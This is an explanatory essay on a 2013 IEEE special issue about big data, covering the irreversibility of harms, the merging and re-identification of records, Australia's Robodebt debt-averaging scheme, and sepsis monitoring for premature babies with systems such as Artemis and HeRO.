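# Katina Michael and Keith Miller's 2013 special issue on the opportunities and risks of big data

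## The special issue and its editors' argument

In June 2013 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a special issue of its monthly magazine *Computer* titled "Big Data: New Opportunities and New Challenges". The guest editors, Katina Michael and Keith W. Miller, gathered five articles on what happens when companies, governments and hospitals collect data on a very large scale and use computers to draw conclusions from it. In their three-page introduction, *Big Data*, Michael and Miller (2013) argued that society can live with many of the uncertainties for now, but should remember that some of the changes may be impossible to undo.

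It seems fair to read the special issue partly as an attempt by the IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology to reach working engineers. The issue appeared in *Computer*, which goes to members of the IEEE Computer Society, so most of its readers build computer systems or teach others how to. Both editors came from the smaller Society on Social Implications of Technology. The summer masthead of its magazine, IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013), lists Michael, of the University of Wollongong in Australia, as editor and Miller, a computer scientist, as chair of the editorial board. (The masthead gives Miller's address as the University of Illinois at Springfield, but a catalogue entry for Michael and Miller gives it as the University of Missouri.) Some of the contributors were colleagues. Jeremy Pitt of Imperial College London was an associate editor of the same magazine,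 and Roger Clarke, an Australian privacy consultant, had just written with Michael about the tracking of mobile phones. Michael also made three recordings to go with the issue, one of them about the society and its magazine.

"Big data" is a loose term. Wigan and Clarke (2013), in *Big Data's Big Unintended Consequences*, pointed out that people use it for single very large data sets, for collections merged from many sources, and even for the techniques of analysis. Physical scientists seem to have used the term first, for the output of genome projects and particle colliders. Concerns arise mainly when the data is about people rather than things like protons.

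Big data relies mainly on two operations, aggregation and repurposing. Data aggregation means combining records from separate sources into one collection. Repurposing means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. A supermarket loyalty card can involve both. The shop has to record a shopper's purchases to award points. If the marketing department then uses that record to decide which offers to send and when, it is repurposing the data. If the company also joins the record to a log of the shopper's visits to its website and movements around the store, it is aggregating data, and it can draw conclusions that neither source could support alone. Wigan and Clarke noted that one result is prices that change with what the seller knows, not always in the buyer's favour.

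The five articles approach big data from different angles. Jess Hemerly wrote about public policy for innovation that depends on data. Paul Tallon wrote about corporate governance, or how a company should manage data that is valuable but expensive and risky to keep. Pitt and his colleagues wanted communities to use pooled data to build a shared awareness of their own situation. Marcus Wigan and Clarke described the unintended consequences, above all the harms to individuals. Carolyn McGregor described the monitoring of premature babies in intensive care, the issue's clearest example of a benefit.

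### What the editors claimed

Michael and Miller's thesis is that society can live with "many of the uncertainties" of big data for now, in the hope that the benefits will outweigh the harms. But they say it should not blind itself to the "possible irreversibility of changes" to society, "whether good or bad".

The editors are careful to write "many of", which allows for uncertainties that society should not tolerate even now. They call the second part a hope, and it is one, because nobody in 2013 had an estimate of the total benefits and harms. The third part matters most to the argument because irreversibility changes how benefits and harms should be weighed, even when they themselves stay the same.

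Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a new use of data brings a benefit worth 10 a year for ten years. There is a 30 per cent chance that it also does harm worth 30 a year, and nobody can tell whether it does until a year has passed. The expected harm is 9 a year (30 per cent of 30), so the expected net benefit is 1 a year.

- **If society can stop the practice**, the first year is worth 1 on average. After that there is a 70 per cent chance that the practice proves harmless and the other nine years bring 90, and a 30 per cent chance that society calls a halt and they bring nothing. The total is 1 + 0.7 × 90 = 64.
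- **If society cannot stop it**, the total is ten years at 1 a year, or 10.
- **If society waits a year** and finds out from a small trial first, the total is 0.7 × 90 = 63.

With the same odds and stakes, starting at once is slightly better than waiting if the practice is reversible (64 against 63), but much worse if it is irreversible (10 against 63). Economists call the value of being able to change course later "option value", and a comparison of average benefit with average harm leaves it out.

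The editors' advice to "live with it for now and hope that the benefits win" is decent for changes that society can reverse, but bad for those it can't, since they happen in the meantime. The advice is consistent if it means that people should tolerate uncertainty about the first kind of change and be much warier of uncertainty about the second. But someone then has to tell the two apart, and the abstract doesn't list any irreversible changes, explain how to recognise one, or say what to do about it. Michael and Miller's keywords, which include privacy, security, wearables, video and health, only identify areas to examine. The editors ask for attention but no specific action, so an engineer could agree with their entire thesis and continue building the same things.

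The argument has a second gap, in its use of "we". If a lender turns someone down because of a bad record, the lender and the applicant do not face the same uncertainty. Wigan and Clarke complain later in the issue that these harms are externalities, meaning that they fall on people other than those who run the system. A society can find a risk tolerable on average because the people who find it intolerable are few or have no say.

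In the editors' defence, irreversibility does not always count in favour of waiting, and their phrase "whether good or bad" allows for this. A hospital that learns to spot an infection earlier will want to keep that ability. Waiting can also do permanent damage. A year's delay did little harm in the example above, but if the benefit is the survival of premature babies, some of them will die during that year. The example also assumed that a small trial would reveal the harm. With data about people that may be false, because some harms appear only once somebody has combined the records of millions. If society can learn only by going ahead, it gains nothing by waiting, and the better course is to go ahead in a way that makes it possible to turn back.

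The editors were also introducing contributors who disagreed with one another. The editors' sentence had to be broad enough to cover both McGregor's discussion of hospital wards and the position of Wigan and Clarke, who wanted tight controls immediately. It covers both, but is vague as a result.

### Changes that might not be undone

Michael was more specific in *Katina Michael*, a long interview with the film-maker Jordan Brown for the documentary *Stare Into The Lights My Pretties*. Speaking in May 2013, a few weeks before the issue came out, she described several changes that she feared would be hard or impossible to reverse. Miller took no part in the interview, so these examples are evidence only of what Michael had in mind.

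One was a permanent identifier. Michael recalled a report from some twenty years earlier by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, about a "Follow-Me-Number" that would stay with a person for life. A bank can replace a stolen credit card number in a few days, but Michael expected a lifelong number to be as impossible to replace as a fingerprint, particularly if it sat on a chip under the skin. She thought mobile phone numbers were already nearly permanent because people would hate to change them. That example somewhat weakens her case, since people can change their phone numbers with some trouble. Whoever designs an identifier can also decide in advance whether to allow a replacement, so it seems society could still decline to make this irreversible change.

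Her example from history is harder to answer. A date of birth, a medical condition or a previous marriage may reveal little by itself, Michael told Brown, but together such facts allow someone to "infer almost anything", and how they are used depends on who is in power. She pointed to the Nazi government, which had only punch cards but used records of people's religion to single them out for persecution. Her argument assumes only that records outlast governments, so it applies even if today's government is benign. Deleting the records helps only if it happens before the regime changes. The weakness is that nobody can say how likely such a change is, and by the editors' own account this is one of the uncertainties that "we" are to live with for now.

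Michael's third worry was habit. She said it took thirty years to recognise that fast food causes obesity, and asked whether people would grasp the effects of constant smartphone use only when the next generation had copied the behaviour and it was "too late". This is thin evidence, because it is an analogy and entrenched habits do sometimes change, as smoking did. But it does show that how quickly people discover a harm matters. In the worked example, society discovered the harm after one year and had nine left to benefit from stopping. If the discovery had taken thirty years, the power to stop a ten-year practice would have been worth nothing, and the reversible case would have scored the same 10 as the irreversible one.

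She also gave an example involving a single household. A thief uses a stolen card to pay an escort service, and the charge appears on the cardholder's statement. The bank refunds the money but won't remove the charge from the statement, and compensation can't undo the argument that has already happened at home.

### Older worries, and the month of publication

Alarm about data was not new in 2013. Roger Clarke had coined the word "dataveillance" in 1986, and *Roger Clarke’s Dataveillance and Information Privacy Home-Page* defines it as the systematic use of personal data systems to investigate or monitor what people do or communicate. The concern was that reading the records people leave behind takes far less staff and money than following them around, so an organisation that could once afford to watch only a few suspects can afford to watch everybody. In *Information technology and dataveillance*,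 Clarke (1988) distinguished personal dataveillance, which is aimed at a particular individual, from mass dataveillance, which covers whole groups in search of individuals worth a closer look. He asked for stronger safeguards and a formal policy framework against both, and wrote that bringing together data from "hitherto separate sources" makes either kind easier.

That history is awkward for the phrase "for now". Clarke had asked for safeguards twenty-five years before the special issue, and he was still asking for them inside it. His website also carries a sketch of how matters stood by the mid-2020s, in which organisations have gone beyond exploiting records that happen to exist and collect data for the express purpose of watching behaviour. Clarke has campaigned on the subject for decades and is hardly a neutral witness. Still, if the account is even roughly right, the direction of travel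 has not reversed in almost forty years. (Which doesn't prove that it can't.)

Two years before the special issue, Boyd and Crawford's *Six Provocations for Big Data* (2011) described computer scientists, economists, sociologists and others rushing to get data about people, while scholars and others already debated its benefits and harms. Boyd and Crawford wanted researchers to question the assumptions and biases behind the enthusiasm, starting with how automated research changes what counts as knowledge. Weighing benefits against harms was therefore familiar by 2013. Michael and Miller emphasized the question of whether society could go back if it weighed them wrongly.

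The disclosures about the US National Security Agency (NSA) began in the month the special issue was published. On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. A day later the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* reported on PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained users' data from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other internet companies. Edward Snowden, who had worked for the NSA as a contractor, supplied the documents. The special issue was not a response to these disclosures, since Wigan and Clarke, for instance, had dated their final text 25 March.

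Michael had come close to the subject in May, however, when Brown asked her what would happen if the NSA collected the data that Google, Facebook and Twitter held. She answered that Google at least published figures on the requests it received from law enforcement agencies, but nothing comparable existed for secret intelligence organisations, and she saw no reason to exempt them from needing a warrant. She feared that the next ten years would bring monitoring without warrants, which was already under way when she spoke.

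The episode exposes a problem with the editors' advice that their critics could not have pointed to a month earlier. Telling people not to blind themselves to a change assumes that they can see it. Engineers, voters and most legislators could not watch for a secret programme, and they learned of it only through a leak. Michael's demand for transparency about intelligence requests addresses this problem directly, and is more useful than the general call to stay alert. Later events also complicate the idea of irreversibility. In 2015 the US Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records with the USA Freedom Act, so the practice could be reversed once people knew about it, although the law could not undo anything the agency had already learned from the records.

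A year after the disclosures, Michael returned to the theme with Xi Chen, a professor of marketing and electronic commerce at Nanjing University. In the fall 2014 issue of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, they illustrated the hopeful half of the 2013 argument with examples. Residents of Jakarta were reporting floods on Twitter, some with photographs or their location, and partner organisations could use the messages to see, almost house by house, which areas were worst affected. In China's largest cities, people might report by text message where clean drinking water was lacking. In both cases, the people who stand to gain from the data supply it themselves, and do so knowingly.

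Michael and Chen did not think this settled the matter. They asked when citizens would be able to donate data from their phones and household utilities without risking harm to themselves and their families, and they suspected that private utility companies would use smart meter readings to scrutinise subscribers and earn more from them. Big data "can be used for us or against us", they wrote, and it is up to people to anticipate the risks and introduce safeguards. That goes further than the 2013 sentence because it gives readers something to do besides keep watch, and because it includes a condition that designers can build into a system, which is that people opt in. This kind of consent works best for changes that were reversible anyway, since a resident of Jakarta who regrets taking part can stop sending messages but cannot retract those already sent.

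## How combined data becomes a decision about a person

Michael and Miller wrote about uncertainty for society as a whole. Wigan and Clarke were more concerned with how it affects one person, for instance through a refused loan or benefit. Their account is easiest to follow as a sequence, although they did not present it as one. An organisation collects data for one purpose, and somebody merges it with other data. Analysts use an algorithm to draw an inference from the combined data, an organisation acts on the inference, and the person concerned bears the consequences if it is wrong.

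### From collection to consequence

Collection often starts with a good reason. A mobile network has to know roughly where a phone is to connect a call. Wigan and Clarke complained that engineers had designed networks to locate phones much more precisely than calls require, and that devices and apps shared the locations mostly without effective consent. Loyalty cards expanded similarly, giving retailers access to purchases made far beyond their own shops.

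Merging records adds three problems. Disclosing and combining them may not be lawful, and Wigan and Clarke observed that organisations sometimes settle this question but sometimes merely assert or assume an answer. The records also differ in accuracy. If four databases each hold correct records for 95 per cent of people, and their errors are unrelated, only about 81 per cent of people will have correct records in all four. Finally, entries that look alike may mean different things. "Income" on a tax return is a year's total, while "income" on a benefit form may be the amount received in the past fortnight.

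Merging can also improve data, which Wigan and Clarke did not discuss. When two sources disagree, comparing them reveals an error that neither would reveal alone, but the data improves only if somebody then finds out which source is right.

Wigan and Clarke's main government example was Australian. Since 1997 a single agency, Centrelink, had handled about 100 welfare programmes. In 2011 the government merged it with the operator of the national health insurance scheme to form the Department of Human Services. Officials were also bringing the country's health databases together, using an identifier that the same department managed. Wigan and Clarke thought this made a mockery of data protection law, but they did not report any wrong decision that resulted.

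Organisations often answer such worries by removing names. Wigan and Clarke replied that rich data allows re-identification, which means working out whom a nameless record describes. This can take very little location data. In a city of 1,000,000 people divided evenly into 1,000 districts, a nameless phone that spends its nights in one district belongs to one of 1,000 residents. If those residents' workplaces are spread evenly over the same districts, an average of one resident works in the district where the phone spends its working days. Real commuting is less even, so some people would be harder to find and others easier, but anyone who knows where a neighbour works could probably pick out the neighbour's phone.

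Organisations then draw inferences from the combined data. Wigan and Clarke wrote that organisations can rarely explain the results in terms that ordinary people understand, and that many inferences have no coherent justification. They wanted the inferences tested empirically before anyone acted on them. But tests cost money, cause delay and may spoil a business model, so organisations tend to assume that the inferences are true.

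The person affected may be refused a loan or stopped at a border without learning why, or even that anyone made a decision. Wigan and Clarke called the result a denial of due process, the fair procedure that an accused person can normally expect. The accusation is unclear, the accuser is unknown, and the accused has to prove their innocence. Often the agency's staff can't help, because they don't understand why the person was singled out either. The arrangement persists because an organisation that doesn't suffer for its mistakes has little reason to pay for the tests that would find them.

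### Populations and individuals

Wigan and Clarke's most useful distinction is between generalisation, using data to learn about a population, and particularisation, using it to single out individuals. They accepted that there may be statistical grounds for ignoring flaws in the data when generalising, but argued that somebody has to confront those flaws when a decision concerns one person.

In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 people have committed fraud. A test gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time for both the guilty and the innocent.

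- Of the 1,000 guilty people, the test flags 950.
- Of the 999,000 innocent people, it wrongly flags 5 per cent, or 49,950.
- That makes 50,900 flagged people, of whom 950 are guilty. This is 1.9 per cent.

The 95 per cent is the chance that a guilty person gets flagged, though it is easily mistaken for the chance that a flagged person is guilty. Innocent people outnumber guilty ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among them means that most flagged people are innocent.

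The same results are excellent for generalisation. If *x* is the share of people who have committed fraud, the test should flag a share of 0.95*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*). It flagged 5.09 per cent, and solving for *x* gives 0.1 per cent, which is exactly right. So a test that is wrong about 98 of every 100 people it flags can still measure fraud in the population correctly. (The analyst does have to know the error rates. Someone who believed that the test wrongly flagged 4.9 per cent of innocent people, not 5 per cent, would estimate about 2,100 fraudsters instead of 1,000.)

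The flag is still useful to an investigator, because about one in 54 of the people flagged is guilty, compared with one in 1,000 before. A second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, would cut the pool to about 3,400 people, of whom 27 per cent would be guilty. That is still far too low a proportion to justify sending out bills. The harm depends heavily on whether the organisation treats a flag as a reason to investigate or as proof of guilt.

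### Robodebt

Three years after the special issue, the department that Wigan and Clarke had singled out began billing people whom Centrelink had supposedly overpaid. Its Online Compliance Intervention, which Australians soon called Robodebt, identified them by comparing tax records with benefit records. The fullest academic account is *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2024). Michael edited the 2013 issue and Clarke contributed to it, so they are not independent judges of its foresight. However, their account relies heavily on official inquiries and a court judgment.

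The scheme's central flaw was how it calculated fortnightly income. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held totals for much longer periods, often a full year. The department divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and lawfully draws benefits from January to June. Her benefit is A$480 a fortnight, close to the maximum unemployment benefit in 2018, which *Using Machine Learning to Create an Early Warning System for Welfare Recipients* (2020) gives as A$12,400 a year. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

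- **In reality** she earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. Centrelink correctly paid her 13 × A$480 = A$6,240, and she owes nothing.
- **After averaging** she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. On that income her benefit should have been A$480 − A$450 = A$30, so she appears to have received A$450 too much, 13 times over. Her false debt is A$5,850.

The department often added a 10 per cent recovery fee, which would bring the bill to A$6,435, more than all the benefits she received. Averaging also makes her income from July to December look too low, but that does not help her, because she claimed nothing in those months.

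Officially, the department spread earnings only over the period that the employer reported to the tax office. With correct dates, this woman would have had no false debt. But employers had to supply only an annual figure, and Clarke and colleagues thought it very likely that the department often used the wrong period. Even correct dates would not have protected people with irregular shifts from false debts, and only 2 to 6 per cent of people on the two main payments had stable earnings.

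The A$1,000 figure was correct as the woman's average fortnightly income over the year, but false when the department used it to describe a particular fortnight.

Before 2016, staff investigated the discrepancies that data matching found and could ask employers for details. The new scheme passed this work to the recipients, some of whom had to find payslips more than seven years old, at first within 21 days. The early letters did not include a telephone number. The scheme assigned a debt to people who did not produce acceptable evidence. The number of notices rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week, and no official checked them before they went out.

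*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that appeals overturned some people's debts but did not stop the scheme, and that many others never contested the notice. Tribunals had made ten decisions against the department by March 2017, but the department kept test cases out of the Federal Court until 2019. The government withdrew the scheme that November and conceded in May 2020 that all debts raised by averaging were unlawful.

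The department had raised debts against 433,000 people, about 2 per cent of Australian adults. The government wrote off A$1.751 billion in claimed debts, roughly A$4,000 a person, and repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people. (The University of Queensland (2022), in *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*, gave the Federal Court's slightly different figures, A$1.73 billion and A$751 million.)

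A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on 7 July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that averaging broke social security law, which requires officials to use the income a person actually received in the fortnight. It also found that senior executives had suppressed legal advice from late 2014 warning of this, and that executives and the minister had misled a Cabinet committee. Its report discussed three suicides. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that the renamed department, Services Australia, design its processes with an emphasis on the people they serve.

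Two class action settlements have provided for compensation, separate from refunds. The first paid about A$112 million in 2022. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* describes these payments as similar to the interest people could have earned on the money they had repaid. The lawyers appealed, and the Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million in additional compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, more than eleven years after the first wave of letters. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that about 125,000 people would share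 the compensation, an average of A$3,800 each.

### What the 2013 article foresaw

Wigan and Clarke got much right. They named the agency and the use of big data against welfare fraud, and warned about officials who treat similar-looking entries as equivalent. They also described the reversed burden of proof and how little power the individual has against the institution.

Their point about legality also held up. Clarke (2018), in *Centrelink's Big Data 'Robo-Debt' Fiasco of 2016-20*, explained how the department avoided a binding code that applied when agencies matched records by tax file number. It sent the tax office names, birth dates and old addresses instead, and the tax office looked up the numbers, so only unenforceable guidelines applied. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission later saw a "serious question" over whether the tax office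 had disclosed the information lawfully.

They were less right about the source of the danger. They worried about complex inferences that nobody could explain, but the scheme relied on dividing by 26, which anyone can explain. Clarke, Michael and Abbas concede that serious problems arise even with analytics that people can understand. In the worked case, the tax record and the woman's own declarations are both accurate, so the problem was not bad data in the usual sense either. The simplicity may have helped in the end, since journalists and tribunals could see what was wrong, but the scheme still ran for more than three years.

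In their 2013 article, Wigan and Clarke also treat the harm as unintended, caused by organisations that assume their problems away. In the Robodebt case, government lawyers had identified the problem before the launch, and executives suppressed the advice. Wigan and Clarke's remedy for doubtful inferences was more testing, but that does little good if the people in charge can suppress the result.

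Taxpayers also bore part of the cost, though only after recipients had carried the debts for years. The government had forecast savings of A$3.7 billion over four years, but SBS reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* that the eventual cost to the government was more than A$2.4 billion. Problems with automated penalties have also continued elsewhere in the welfare system. In October 2026 Brookes reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that the employment department was about to resume severe penalties for welfare recipients, which it had begun suspending more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden computer system.

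### The missing error rates

Wigan and Clarke wrote that careless use of big data "often results in poor decisions", but they gave no figures for how many decisions were made or what share were wrong, and they did not compare them with decisions by human officials, who also make mistakes.

Clarke (2014) returned to the subject a year later in *Big Data, Big Risks*, describing seven scenarios in which organisations misuse big data. In one, a company under pressure from regulators searches its transactions for fraud. Most of the suspects it investigates turn out to be innocent, some threaten to sue, and the investigators go back to their old methods. In another, a welfare agency notices that children who have had several foster parents are more often unemployed later, so it keeps children in placements that don't suit them.

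This does not answer the objection, and Clarke did not claim that it did. He wrote that the scenarios mixed reported elements with hypothetical ones and were no substitute for case studies. He designed all seven to end badly, so they cannot show how often real projects do. Correspondence from a colleague inspired the foster-care scenario.

The scenarios can show how errors arise, and in hindsight they seem to do that well. In one, researchers arbitrarily split long-period rainfall records into shorter periods, which is the mistake Robodebt made with wages. Clarke also raised the possibility that an organisation would automatically send out notices requiring people to show cause, two years before Centrelink did something very similar.

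Robodebt supplies some of the missing numbers. In his 2018 account, Clarke estimated from incomplete and inconsistent official data that the first 210,000 letters led to 126,000 debts, and that the agency pursued 86,000 of these in full, equal to 41 per cent of the letters. That figure includes people who owed nothing but couldn't find their payslips, so it is not an accuracy rate. Robodebt is also only one scheme, famous because it failed, so we can learn little from it about big data in general.

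Under the older process, before 2016, only about a quarter of the people who received compliance notices turned out to owe anything, so human investigators were also wrong about most of the people they approached. Despite that error rate, they did far less damage, because they approached far fewer people and did not treat averaged income as sufficient proof of a debt.

Every Robodebt debt that rested on averaging was unlawful, but nobody knows how many of the people affected had in fact been overpaid by Centrelink. The department held the records, but Clarke and colleagues found no sign that it had ever tried to work this out.

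## Monitoring premature babies: the issue's example of benefit

Big data monitoring of newborns in intensive care has a better record of testing than Robodebt, although the best test was of a different system from the one in the special issue. In *Big Data in Neonatal Intensive Care*, Carolyn McGregor (2013) argued that big data had "great potential" to help hospitals detect and prevent deadly conditions earlier. She is a health informatics researcher at what is now Ontario Tech University in Canada and leads the Artemis project, which analyses the signals from a baby's bedside monitors as they arrive.

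### What a heartbeat can show

The project mainly targets late-onset sepsis, a dangerous whole-body reaction to infection that can develop after a baby's first three days or so. Its first signs are vague. In Health Data Management's *Project applies big data to treat the smallest babies*, McGregor recalled that the most reliable warning could be a nurse saying that the baby was not the same as the day before.

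The illness may already be severe by the time it is obvious. But a premature baby's heartbeat may change hours or days before the diagnosis, as Moorman, Carlo and colleagues (2011) explained in *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring*. The gaps between beats vary less than usual, and the heart sometimes slows briefly. Nobody is sure why, though one theory involves the vagus nerve, which slows the heart and may also help reduce inflammation. Infection can disturb breathing too. *Aligning neonatal sepsis triage diagnostics with WHO target product profiles* describes pauses followed by a drop in blood oxygen.

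Most of this doesn't show on an ordinary chart. According to *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis*, the average heart rate of babies in one large trial rose only from 159 to 160 beats a minute in the hours around diagnosis. Nurses traditionally wrote down one figure an hour. McGregor told Lopez (2013), in *Saving Lives of Premature Babies with Real-Time Analytics*, that in an hour a premature baby's heart beats more than 7,000 times and the baby takes more than 2,000 breaths. McGregor, who had started out building information systems for a bank and then worked in retail, told Lopez that understanding the babies was very similar, as a computing problem, to understanding customers.

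### How Artemis works

Artemis began running at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto in August 2009. It takes its data from the monitors already at the bedside. *Next Generation Neonatal Health Informatics with Artemis*, by McGregor, Catley and colleagues, lists heart rate, breathing rate, the breathing waveform, blood oxygen and, when available, blood pressure. By 2015, the Toronto pilot could read the electrocardiogram (the electrical trace of the heartbeat) 512 times a second and twelve other measurements once a second, according to *Real-Time and Retrospective Health-Analytics-as-a-Service*, by Khazaei, McGregor and colleagues.

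Artemis applies its rules to data as it arrives, whereas an ordinary database stores data before anyone queries it. For example, to detect apnoea, a pause in breathing, the software examines a short window of each signal and turns the numbers into a description, such as "not breathing" or "heart rate falling". It then compares the descriptions with the clinical rule, which counts a pause as apnoea if it lasts more than 20 seconds, or less if the baby's heart rate or blood oxygen also changes.

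The team did not want to add to the many alarms that nurses already hear. A single mild apnoea may mean nothing, but a cluster can be an early sign of sepsis, so Artemis is meant to give the doctor a summary of events over time. After a baby goes home, researchers can search the stored signals for patterns that came before an illness. If clinical research confirms a pattern, they add it to Artemis as a new rule. McGregor and colleagues contrasted these rules, which clinicians can read, with neural networks, whose workings doctors can't follow. Readable rules partly address Wigan and Clarke's complaint about inferences that nobody can explain.

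In the version for clinical use, the software raises an alarm when it detects the start of a complication, and staff can look back over a week or more of the baby's data. For years, though, staff saw none of this. McGregor and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Artemis had "no impact on care at the bedside", Khazaei and colleagues repeated the point in 2015, and in 2018 a newer version still had no bedside display. An IT World Canada article gave a different impression, saying that Artemis "immediately alerts health care teams", though it also described the project as a blind study with no results yet.

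One example of how clinicians might respond to a warning comes from a hospital that uses a different heart-rate monitor. Under the guideline in *Biomarker Potential of Interleukin-6 in Differentiating Necrotizing Enterocolitis from Late-Onset Sepsis*, staff first test the baby's blood for signs of inflammation. If the levels are high, they take a blood culture to check for growing bacteria and start antibiotics. If the baby already looks seriously ill, they take the culture and start antibiotics immediately, without waiting for the first test.

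Artemis has grown slowly. By 2011 it had collected data from 174 babies at SickKids and, since April 2010, from 203 at a Rhode Island hospital, which sent one set of readings a minute. In Toronto in 2012, it collected about 1,256 readings a second from each baby, or roughly 600 megabytes a day, according to Pawsey's *Protecting Lives of Premature Babies*. In 2018 the system could follow up to 68 babies at once in two Ontario hospitals. At the larger one, it received about three million data points an hour from each baby, or about 830 a second. An undated Ontario Tech University page, *Neonatology*, lists three hospitals using Artemis, two in Ontario and one in India, and three former partners, including SickKids.

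### Does it save lives?

Artemis has shown that hospitals can analyse this much data as it arrives. *The Artemis project pushing new frontiers in healthcare analytics* (2016), the project's account in Canadian Healthcare Technology, gives this as the purpose of the 2009 pilot. The team also measured the reliability of a cloud version from March to September 2018. It was available 99.7 per cent of the time at Southlake Regional Health Centre and 96.6 per cent at McMaster Children's Hospital, which amounts to about seven days of unplanned downtime at McMaster in seven months. Most of those failures must have affected only a few beds, because 45 of the 51 had better than 99.5 per cent availability.

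There is much less evidence on health. Pawsey, an Australian supercomputing centre, says Artemis can tell types of apnoea apart with 98 per cent accuracy and has prevented babies from receiving too much oxygen, which can damage their eyes. The accuracy figure is about detection, and it does not show how many alarms would be false. Preventing excess oxygen would benefit babies, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the team's statements that Artemis had not affected care. Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether Artemis reduces deaths or complications. The project's list of publications, which runs to 2020, covers algorithms, computing systems and consent, but seems to include no such trial.

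A simpler device, the HeRO monitor, does have one. It uses only the heartbeat. Software measures how much the gaps between beats vary, how lopsided that variation is (which picks up the brief slowdowns) and how irregular the sequence is. A statistical model combines the three measures into one number, which estimates the baby's risk of sepsis over the next 24 hours as a multiple of the average risk.

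Between April 2004 and May 2010, Moorman and colleagues enrolled 3,003 babies with birth weights under 1,500 grams at nine American hospitals. Every baby was monitored, but the researchers randomly assigned whether staff could see the baby's score. Staff knew that a rising score was a reason to examine the baby and consider blood tests, but the researchers did not require them to act on it.

Of the 1,489 babies whose scores were hidden, 152 (10.2 per cent) died, compared with 122 (8.1 per cent) of the 1,500 whose scores were visible. That is one fewer death for every 48 babies whose scores were visible.

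There are reasons to be cautious about the result for deaths. The researchers had chosen as their main outcome the number of days a baby spent alive and off a ventilator in the first 120. It improved by 2.3 days, which could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.08). Deaths were one of four secondary outcomes, and their p-value of 0.04 is above the 0.0125 threshold set by the usual correction for testing four outcomes. Two of the researchers held shares in the company that makes the monitor.

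On the other hand, death is hard to misclassify, and no hospital had more deaths among the babies with visible scores. Deaths were also lower among babies with proven sepsis, as they should be if the monitor works as intended. Of these babies, 10.0 per cent of those with visible scores died within 30 days, against 16.1 per cent of the others. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Later papers that reanalyse the same babies don't settle the matter. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival*, for instance, cites a fall in deaths after infection from 19.6 to 11.8 per cent, using figures from the same trial.

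Recent work has concentrated on better prediction. Kumar, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning system enables just-in-time risk-stratified sepsis evaluations*, studied a successor called POWS, which adds blood oxygen to heart rate. They reviewed 191 occasions between November 2024 and September 2025 when doctors at St. Louis Children's Hospital suspected sepsis, and calculated the POWS score for the hour before each one. Only 21 turned out to be sepsis.

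- **Above the cutoff** were 47 cases, of which 15 were sepsis (32 per cent).
- **Below the cutoff** were 144 cases, of which 6 were sepsis (4 per cent).

So the score sorts babies usefully, but doctors who relied on it to withhold antibiotics would have left six sick babies untreated. It also worked much better for the least mature babies, detecting 12 of 13 cases before 32 weeks, counted from the start of the pregnancy, but only one of five from 36 weeks onwards. These figures probably overstate its accuracy slightly, because the researchers picked the cutoff that worked best on the same cases.

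Kumar and colleagues did not test whether babies do better when doctors see the score. A recently completed pilot with 144 babies could not test this either. Veeva's *Integrated predictive monitoring for sepsis and necrotizing enterocolitis* describes the pilot as a "behind the scenes" exercise in the computer lab, using hospital records.

### Why the usual objections are weaker here

A baby on a monitor like HeRO can benefit from the data collected, unlike the people whose records were used in Robodebt. The data comes from a sensor on the baby's body, so nobody has to guess whether entries in two databases mean the same thing. Sensors do slip, though, and Khazaei and colleagues listed noise removal among their unsolved problems. A nurse or doctor also examines the baby before treatment, and the family does not have to prove that a score is wrong.

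But the argument that the data serves the patient did not apply to Artemis during the years when staff could not see its results. Any benefit from those babies' data would go to later patients. Helping later patients can be a good reason to collect data, and much medical research depends on it, but consent matters more when the patients supplying the data do not benefit.

False alarms are a problem even with a monitor that helps babies. In the HeRO trial, the average risk of proven sepsis in the next 24 hours was 0.62 per cent. A score of four means four times the average risk, or about 2.5 per cent, so roughly 39 of every 40 babies with that score will not have proven sepsis within a day. The fraud test had the same problem, but false alarms matter less here because staff usually respond by checking the baby more closely rather than by sending someone a bill.

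Closer examination still has drawbacks. Staff took about 10 per cent more blood cultures from the babies whose scores were visible. These babies also spent slightly longer on antibiotics (15.7 days against 15.0), although that difference may be due to chance. Unnecessary antibiotics disturb a baby's gut bacteria and encourage resistance.

However, some alarms that look false are useful. *Clinical correlates of a high cardiorespiratory risk score* compared 111 spikes in the POWS score with 111 control times. Only 52 per cent of the spikes came with a suspected or confirmed infection, but 77 per cent came near some significant medical event, such as worsening breathing. The figure for control times was 50 per cent, which reflects how ill these babies are.

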